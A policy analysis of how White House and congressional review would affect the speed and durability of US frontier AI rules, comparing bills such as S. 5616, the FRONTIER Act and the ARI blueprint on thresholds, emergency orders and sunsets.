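# How legislative and executive review of AI rulemaking affects the speed and durability of rules

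## How a rule is made and who can delay, block or undo it

In the United States, agencies write most of the detailed requirements that bind industry. Congress passes a statute giving an agency power over a subject, such as workplace chemicals or nuclear reactors, and the agency uses that power to issue rules, which have the same force as the statute. Federal agencies usually issue more than 3,000 final rules a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013).

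Elected officials retain some control over rulemaking. The president's staff read drafts before publication, Congress can cancel a finished rule, and under some laws a rule has no effect until a president or a legislature approves it. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records the old complaint that these controls address, which is that the officials who write rules do not answer to voters as directly as members of Congress do. Each control also takes time and gives somebody a chance to stop the rule.

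Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is hard to regulate under this arrangement because the models change within months. Suppose that Congress has told an agency to make developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. No such federal rule exists, but the steps it would go through, from statute to court review, are known.

### From statute to courtroom

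Congress acts first, because an agency can write the testing rule only if a law gives it the power. No agency had that power in June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law establishing broad authority over the development or use of AI.

The wording of a statute can affect whether an agency's rule survives in court years later. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, say a licensing scheme for models would certainly count as a major question. The AI Now Institute, a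 research group critical of the large technology companies, advises Congress to give the agency explicit power to interpret unclear terms, but concedes that a court might still decide that Congress had delegated too much power.

Drafting comes next, and the agency controls it. For the testing rule, staff must decide which models to cover, which tests to require and what counts as a failure, and must gather evidence for each choice. A court will later ask whether those choices were arbitrary, and it may require more. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had to show a "significant risk" before issuing a new health standard. If the agency never finishes, there is no rule, although an aggrieved party can ask a court to compel action that the agency has unreasonably delayed.

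The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office. President Reagan set up this White House review by executive order in 1981, and President Clinton's 1993 order still governs it. OIRA sends the draft to other agencies, checks the cost-benefit analysis, and compares the rule with the president's policies. The order covers "significant" rules, including those that raise novel legal or policy issues, so the testing rule would almost certainly qualify. For decades, OIRA received no rules from independent agencies, which are regulators whose heads the law protected from being fired at will by the president.

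OIRA's review can take up to 90 days, according to Mark and Scher. An agency may formally publish its rule if OIRA hasn't returned the draft by then. But OIRA can hold a rule for much longer, as it did with the silica dust standard, because few agency heads will publish against the wishes of the president's staff.

During notice and comment, the agency publishes the proposed rule and cites its legal authority in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days; Mark and Scher expect 30 to 60 days for an ordinary rule and up to 180 for a complex one. The agency must consider the comments, answer them, and explain the final rule. It proceeds if nobody comments. If it ignores a serious objection, a developer who later sues can use that omission against the rule.

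Congress lets agencies avoid this stage in some cases. Guidance documents need no public comment, though they do not bind anyone, and rules on military or foreign affairs are also exempt. An agency may also skip comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which agencies had issued about a third of federal rules without prior notice. Judges read the good-cause exception narrowly. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted it for a 2003 rule on revoking the licenses of pilots who posed a security risk, but a district court halted the COVID-19 mask mandate for public transport partly because the health agency had misused the exception. A testing rule issued this way would come out months earlier but face a greater risk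 in court.

A rule that makes developers file standard reports needs a separate clearance. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the president's budget office must approve most requests that put identical questions to ten or more persons. Mark and Scher say the process can last up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when the budget office's 60-day review is included. Some of these steps can run alongside the rulemaking. A new set of questions would need a new clearance, so the agency would have to repeat the process whenever it changes its tests.

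After the comment period, the agency revises the rule and OIRA reviews it for up to another 90 days. The agency then publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later if it has large economic effects. If nobody intervenes before that date, the rule becomes binding, but an incoming president can tell agencies to postpone rules that have not yet taken effect.

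Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a rule by passing a fast-track resolution in both chambers, which the president must sign or Congress must pass over a veto. If Congress does nothing, the rule stands. A good-cause rule can take effect without waiting for this review, according to *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. Congress can also block a rule by denying an agency the money to work on it. In the 1990s it barred the Department of Transportation from spending anything on new fuel economy standards, and the department concluded that it had to keep the standard for light trucks at 20.7 miles per gallon.

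Courts review a rule last, and a judge may vacate it if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated the Constitution or failed to follow a required procedure. Judges cannot start a case themselves, so they cannot vacate a rule that nobody challenges.

Agencies must generally use the same procedure to repeal or amend a rule as they used to issue it. *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), takes this principle from a 2015 Supreme Court decision. A later administration that wants to withdraw the testing rule must therefore draft a repeal, take public comments on it and defend it in court. The same principle slows an agency that wants to strengthen or update the rule.

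### What silence does

At several points in this path, the outcome depends on what happens when nobody acts. The Congressional Review Act is a disapproval procedure, so a rule takes effect unless Congress votes against it. Under an approval requirement, a rule has no effect until the legislature votes for it. If the legislature runs out of time to vote, the rule takes effect under a disapproval procedure but not under an approval requirement, whatever its members think of the rule.

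Legislatures often run out of time, committee chairs can decline to schedule a vote, and in the US Senate a minority can usually hold up a bill unless a special procedure prevents it. If Congress had to vote on each of 3,000 rules a year, members would face about a dozen votes every working day. An AI regulator would issue far fewer rules, and a statute could require a prompt vote on them. Without that requirement, one person who controls the calendar could block the testing rule even if no majority opposed it.

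Under a disapproval procedure, opponents of a rule must win a majority in both chambers and then obtain the president's signature to cancel it. Congress once gave itself an easier method, the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers or a committee cancel a rule without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck it down at the federal level in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The choice between requiring approval and allowing disapproval also affects how easily voters can tell who is responsible for the result. A recorded approval vote shows which legislators supported a rule, but voters have much less information when a rule survives because Congress never voted or dies because a chair never scheduled a vote.

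### Measuring speed, durability and accountability

Speed is the time from the legal mandate to the date the rule becomes binding. If there is no mandate, the time runs from the start of work on the rule. The choice of starting point can change the result by years, because an agency may wait a long time after a mandate before starting work. Rules that are never finished have no end date, so an average of finished rules makes a system that blocks difficult rules look faster than it is.

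Durability is how long a rule stays in force with its main requirements intact. Age alone is a poor guide, since a rule can stay in force for years under a government that supports it. Surviving a change of government is a harder test. If an amendment made the tests in the testing rule optional, the rule would not count as durable, even if it stayed on the books.

Accountability here means that an identifiable elected official approved the rule or could have stopped it, and gave public reasons. A president who signs a rule and publishes an explanation fully meets this standard. White House review meets it only in part, because the president could have stopped the rule, but an appointed official runs the review and the public may never learn why the text changed. A legislature that lets a disapproval deadline pass could have blocked the rule but gave no reasons for letting it stand.

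### A simple model of delay and survival

Two pieces of arithmetic connect the number of reviewers to the fate of a rule. If the stages run one after another, the total delay *T* is the sum of the time that each one takes:

*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

If reviewer *i* blocks the rule with probability *p*ᵢ, and the reviewers decide independently, the chance *S* that the rule gets through is the product of the chances of passing each of them:

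*S* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

In an invented example, drafting the testing rule takes 12 months, including public comment, White House review takes 3, and the wait before the rule takes effect is 2, for a total of 17 months. If OIRA and Congress each have a 20% chance of blocking the rule, its chance of getting through is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A third reviewer with the same 20% chance would lower that to 51%, even though no single reviewer is especially likely to block the rule.

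One party often holds several of the reviewing offices, so the reviewers' decisions are not independent. Suppose the governing party is friendly to the rule half the time, when each reviewer has a 5% chance of blocking it, and hostile the other half, when the chance is 35%. Each reviewer still blocks the rule 20% of the time on average. The rule now has about a 90% chance of passing both reviewers under the friendly party and a 42% chance under the hostile one. The average, 66%, is close to the 64% of the independent case, but the outcome now depends mostly on which party won the last election.

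A president will seldom sign a resolution cancelling a rule that their own staff cleared, so Congress is most likely to succeed in cancelling a rule just after the presidency changes hands. A delay that looks harmless can therefore lead to a rule being cancelled if it pushes the rule past an election. Agencies that expect OIRA to reject a strict draft may also submit a milder one or none at all, and neither would appear in a count of formal blocks.

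Some rules take far longer than 17 months. An advisory committee reported in 2000 that OSHA took ten years on average to produce a health or safety standard. Formal time limits can't explain ten years by themselves, since Mark and Scher's upper limits for two reviews (90 days each) and a comment period (60 days) total 240 days, not counting drafting or waiting. The prospect of review may still lengthen the drafting, if an agency spends years building a record that it hopes will satisfy OIRA and the courts. Critics call this slowing "ossification" and blame the accumulated procedures. The Congressional Research Service was more careful in 2013, saying that missing data, lawsuits and delays imposed by Congress might matter as much.

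### Seventeen months in AI development

The pace of AI progress is usually measured by the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mainly on software work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies the same measure to cybersecurity. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI reported that the time horizon at 80% reliability on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. From METR's data on software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with the newest model included. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also gave a doubling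 time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, it grows about nineteenfold in 17 months. The table shows the five months of review and waiting separately from the whole delay.

| Assumed doubling time | Growth during 5 months of review and waiting | Growth during all 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 times | 19 times |
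| 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 12 times |
| 8 months | 1.5 times | 4.4 times |

On these numbers, abolishing review would not let the regulator keep up. With a doubling every four months, the 12 months of drafting alone allow an eightfold increase. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from White House review, the paperwork clearance and parts of the ordinary procedure, arguing that the process would outlast the models it was meant to govern. These exemptions would help, but how the agency drafts the rule and what it puts in the text would matter at least as much. A rule that lists particular tests will become outdated quickly. Requiring developers to use the best current tests, and listing those tests in guidance, would slow this, but it would also move the important choices into documents that elected officials may never see and that developers need not obey.

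The growth figures are less reliable at the top of the range. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the best models completed nearly all of them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a METR update whose title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

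In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. He also argues that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. If he is right, regulators have somewhat more time than the table suggests, at least for risks that depend on long, messy projects. Risks from short, easily checked work, such as finding a software vulnerability, are closer to what the benchmarks measure.

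Other evidence from November suggests that rulemakers have less time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. As Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Rulemakers face a practical difficulty because the rate may change while a rule is still in draft.

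### Two expectations about review

Critics of review expect it to delay and weaken rules. Each reviewer adds time, and any reviewer who can block a rule can also bargain over it, so a regulator may give up its strictest requirement to save the rest. Critics expect the harm to accumulate for AI rules, because each update to the tests has to go through the procedure again. They see the ten years at OSHA as a warning, and think the companies that the rule would cover gain most from a long process because they can keep releasing models in the meantime.

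Supporters of review expect it to make rules last longer by winning consent for them. Congress passed the Congressional Review Act "in an effort to increase accountability for costly rules", according to an older guide also titled *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*. A president or legislature that has publicly approved the testing rule will find it awkward to attack later, and officials who helped negotiate it have a reason to defend it. Review can also catch errors before a court does. The mask mandate shows the risk of skipping steps. President Biden issued his 2023 executive order on AI without new legislation, and the next president revoked it.

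The two expectations can both be true, since one is mainly about speed and the other about durability. They conflict over whether the added delay makes rules last longer. Consent from one party's officials may do little to protect a rule once the other party takes power, and a rule that both parties would have supported anyway might have lasted without a formal vote. A fair test therefore has to follow rules past a change of government and count those that failed in review as well as those that passed.

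## Who approves the rules under the US frontier AI bills

No federal frontier AI bill had become law by the start of December 2026, so there is no record of how quickly rules under one would appear or how long they would last. The proposals do show who would have to agree to a rule and what would happen if nobody acted. Under most of them, an agency would write ordinary rules with no new approval step, and the president and Congress would keep their existing powers over regulations, such as White House review and disapproval under the Congressional Review Act. The bills add special approvals mainly for changes to the coverage threshold, which decides which models or developers a law applies to, and for emergency orders to halt a model.

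### From the Romney bill to the FRONTIER Act

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. The under secretary would have had one year to issue regulations, set standards for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would have had to run the test before releasing a model and submit the results. The under secretary could then have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and forbidden its release, subject to appeal to the commerce secretary.

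None of these regulations or decisions needed the president's approval or a vote in Congress. Congress kept control of the definition of a covered model, which started at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The commerce secretary had to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years but could not make them. One official could therefore have banned a covered model within about three months, but could not have extended the testing requirement to a new class of models. The bill died two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

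The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the job to the Department of Energy instead. It would make developers above the same threshold submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This is the clearest approval requirement in any of the federal proposals. The president would also have a role, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

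In early 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that worked within that limit. It relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers. The draft would have established CAISI in law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill's main duties applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

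Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that as fast for Congress on any subject. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation vote that S. 5616 provides for. The bill as introduced does not provide for presidential approval of rules, a special congressional veto or a sunset.

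The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that contains no statutory text. Under the blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum safety standards using its own judgment, and the whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

| | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | ARI blueprint |
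|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Under secretary confirmed by the Senate | Under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary | A federal regulator, possibly in the Commerce Department |
| Special approval of rules by the president or Congress | None | None | None |
| Who can change the compute threshold | Congress | The under secretary can raise it; only Congress can lower it | The regulator |
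| Deadline for the first rules | 1 year | 180 days | None given |
| Expiry | No sunset section | None | 9 years |

### Deadlines and duties that need no rule

The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, covering the safety frameworks that developers must publish, the licensing of outside verifiers, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. Every rule must go through notice and comment, and the bill does not exempt drafts from White House review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Two reviews at the usual maximum of 90 days each would take up all 180 days, leaving no time for drafting or public comment. OIRA could move faster, and the under secretary could try to skip public comment for good cause but might lose in court. The bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

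The bill's sponsors reduced this problem by writing many duties into its text. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model above the threshold, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Within a year of enactment, such a developer would have to publish a framework covering nine listed subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities and how it protects its models from theft. It would also have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows the framework. These duties would apply even if OIRA were still reviewing the rules on what makes a framework good enough.

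Independent verification would have no such protection from delay. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Their deadline falls a year after the under secretary first licenses a verifier able to do the work, and no verifier can be licensed until the licensing rules are finished. An administration that disliked the requirement could therefore postpone it indefinitely, without a repeal by Congress, by not finishing the rules. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the market for verifiers, so Congress would at least learn that none had been licensed.

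How well a requirement works can also depend more on staff than on rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the checks in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation would bind only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

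A bill can also avoid slow rulemaking by imposing no duties. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in August 2026, CAISI would track how far AI systems can carry out AI research, and federal evaluators could request developers' internal figures. CAISI could start quickly because it would need no new rule. But participation would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, so developers could decline.

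### When 10²⁶ operations goes out of date

A compute threshold can become too high if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, as ARI expects. It can also become too low if cheaper chips put many harmless models above it. S. 5616 defines a covered data center as one capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, and a facility running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

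Suppose Congress enacts the threshold in 2027, and by 2029 a developer can train a model with dangerous cyber capabilities using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would fall below the threshold, so the developer would not have to test it for the government.

Under S. 5616, the commerce secretary would recommend a new definition to Congress, based on what models can do. The next report might not be due for up to two years, although the secretary could send one sooner. The recommendation would have no legal force. A member would have to turn it into a bill, get it through committee and both chambers, and get the president to sign it. S. 5616 sets no deadline for these steps, and the developer could release its model in the meantime without a federal review.

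The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would slightly shorten the process of changing the definition, because the energy secretary would send Congress a finished version that members could vote on without drafting their own. Both chambers and the president would still have to agree. Without a guaranteed vote, the resolution could stall, leaving the 10²⁶ threshold in law.

The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the threshold by rule but not lower it, even though it requires the under secretary to choose figures that include the models posing catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore stay outside the law until Congress amended it. The under secretary could exempt harmless models by raising the threshold, but the change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Adding that wait to the 15 months of drafting and White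 House review in the earlier hypothetical example would bring the total to about 21 months.

ARI's regulator could raise or lower the compute threshold and would have to review it on a fixed cycle. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sets no fixed compute threshold. The Commerce Department would decide which models have capabilities that pose significant risks, after consulting developers, researchers and security officials, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A capability test stays relevant as training methods improve, but a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until someone tests it.

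| Proposal | To cover the new model (lower the threshold) | To release harmless models (raise the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | A new Act of Congress | A new Act of Congress |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | A joint resolution approving the energy secretary's definition | A joint resolution approving the energy secretary's definition |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Act of Congress | A rule, with a wait of at least 180 days |
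| ARI blueprint | A decision by the regulator | A decision by the regulator |

If an agency could lower the threshold but needed an ordinary rule to do it, the wait in the same invented example would be 17 months. The agency would still avoid the extra wait for a vote, which might never happen.

### Should Congress keep control of the threshold?

The threshold determines which developers are regulated, which is the main reason to leave it to elected members of Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer just above the threshold could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it broke the reporting requirements, while one just below would owe nothing. An agency that could lower the threshold could extend its authority to companies that Congress never meant to regulate, including new entrants that cannot afford the paperwork. Romney and his colleagues included a statement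 in S. 5616 that new requirements should not keep new entrants out.

The figures also involve political choices that technical evidence cannot settle. The June draft of the Great American AI Act set a $50 million revenue test even for ordinary frontier developers, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with state laws. The FRONTIER Act dropped that test and, for large frontier developers, replaced the $500 million revenue figure with a lower one and a new spending test. The sponsors made these changes within seven weeks, and voters can hold them responsible for the result.

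Congress may not act in time, and its record on AI supports that concern. In July 2026 the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the Great American AI Act, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the draft had been filed as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Obernolte, a member of the House majority at the time who has a graduate degree in AI, called the process "frustratingly slow". That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

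A vote on one number would be simpler than a vote on a 269-page package, so the problem may be smaller than these delays suggest. But a single number would attract less attention, and companies just below the current threshold would have a strong reason to lobby against any change.

If Congress let an agency set the threshold, it could still cancel a new figure under the Congressional Review Act, because the figure would be a rule. But if Congress did nothing, the old figure would remain under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, whereas the regulator's new figure would apply under ARI's blueprint. The old figure is likely to become less accurate each year as training methods improve, which is a reason to let the agency raise or lower it.

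Congress could still protect small companies by fixing the spending threshold in law and letting the regulator adjust only the compute threshold. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so no change to the compute threshold could reach a company that spent less. The spending threshold could also become outdated, because a dangerous model might eventually cost less than $100 million to train. But Congress would have decided what matters most to small companies, which is whether the rules cover them.

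### Emergency orders

Emergency powers let an official act against one model while the general rules are still in draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

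The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would bind the developer on receipt. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days after the request to hold the hearing and decide. If both used all their time, the secretary would have 5 days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making new findings.

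Congress would receive notice of each order within three days but would have no vote on it. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still dismiss a commerce secretary who refused to act, but the secretary, who is appointed rather than elected, would make the legal decision. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, so the public could read the reasons for them.

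Other proposals bring in a judge sooner. Under AEGIS, a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under ARI's blueprint, an order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

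These differences determine whether the model keeps running while its safety is disputed. Anthropic's draft would let it run until the judge ruled, whereas ARI's blueprint would stop it while the court considered the case. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary alone keep it suspended for 45 days without ordinary court review. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

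Anthropic has a direct interest in whether the government would need a judge's order to block a model, since its own models would be subject to the law. US export controls had forced it to suspend access to two models from June 12 until the end of that month, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Requiring an order would protect developers against a government that used a safety power for other purposes, but it would also leave a dangerous model available until the judge decided.

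Representatives Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If Congress enacted both this bill and the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, it would have to decide which department was in charge.

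The SAFE AI Act draft delays its ordinary requirements for 18 months but has emergency powers begin early. Supporters can reasonably argue that officials could use these powers to stop the worst cases while the agency took the time to write rules that would survive in court. However, officials need information before they can use an emergency power, and much of it would come from the testing and reporting rules that are not yet in force.

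The FRONTIER Act would also allow emergency orders before its reporting systems were in place. It sets no waiting period for the orders, but it gives the under secretary 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Verifiers would have to warn the secretary of an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours, but none could start work until the licensing rules were finished. In the first months, the secretary would depend on voluntary testing, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and the press for information.

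Emergency orders would not solve the problem of an outdated threshold either. The secretary could halt only frontier models, which the bill defines by the compute used to train them, so the dangerous model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside both the emergency power and the ordinary rules. As a narrow exception, an order halting a frontier model would also cover later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, whatever their size.

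Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix safety gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. Such powers would reduce the need for emergency orders. But they would probably require more detailed rules, which would have to go through the slow process that emergency orders avoid.

### Laws with an expiry date

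A law with a sunset clause expires unless Congress approves it again. The Great American AI Act draft would have set a three-year sunset for its transparency and audit requirements and for its freeze on the broadest state powers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A rule that took 17 months to finish would have had 19 months left before the sunset. Developers that disliked the rule might have preferred to wait for it to expire rather than pay to comply.

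The joint expiry gave both sides a reason to negotiate, because if Congress failed to renew the law, supporters of federal regulation would lose the audits and developers would lose their protection from state rules. That protection was the most disputed part of the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its limits on state laws made it harmful overall as written.

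The FRONTIER Act's duties and its limits on state laws have no expiry date. The federal requirements therefore can't lapse because Congress is too busy to renew them, but a poor bargain with the states would also last until Congress passed a new law.

ARI's nine-year limit would keep a law enacted in 2027 in force through the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, long enough to show whether the rules survive a change of government. The Government Accountability Office would review each part of the system before Congress decided whether to renew it. But the limit is hard to reconcile with ARI's principle that safety standards should never fall below a level already set, because all the rules would lapse at once if Congress failed to vote in 2036.

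### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote. Any bill not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

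Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She might get a stronger bill, but she would lose the Republican co-author whose support could help the law survive a later change of government.

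Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who led the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025 and could lead it again, published her own framework in October, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would write the safety standards. Independent auditors would check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

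The new majorities are too small to pass laws alone. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. A joint resolution approving a new threshold under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could also be vetoed, and it would need the same 60 votes in the Senate unless Congress had created a faster procedure for it.

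Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the president's veto could protect a rule that narrows the law. Trump's Commerce Department could raise the threshold for coverage by rule and release some developers from the law. A Democratic Congress could pass a resolution to cancel that rule, but the president could veto the resolution, and the higher threshold would stand unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto.

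## White House review of regulations and the silica standard

Most of the frontier AI bills would keep White House review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). The average review is short, but OIRA can hold a rule that industry opposes for much longer, as it did with the silica dust standard, which limits how much of a harmful mineral dust workers may breathe.

### How review works under Executive Order 12866

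White House review of regulations follows *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and later presidents kept. It covers executive agencies such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and President Trump extended it to independent agencies in 2025. Each agency sends the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) a list of its planned rules and marks those it considers significant. OIRA then has 10 working days to mark others as significant. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, materially harm a sector or public health, conflict with another agency's work, change the budgetary effect of benefits or grants, or raise novel legal or policy issues.

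The agency sends the draft with an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For the most expensive rules, the agency must quantify the costs and benefits where feasible and explain why it prefers its draft to the alternatives.

OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same material and nothing important has changed. The budget director can extend the review once, by 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, and the order doesn't limit its length. This weakens the deadline considerably, because an agency head whom the president can fire may find it hard to refuse if OIRA suggests requesting one.

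OIRA can return a draft it objects to, with a letter that explains why and cites the relevant part of the order. An agency head who disagrees can take the dispute to the president, who decides it or asks the vice president to. Nobody can sue to enforce the deadline, because the order creates no rights against the government.

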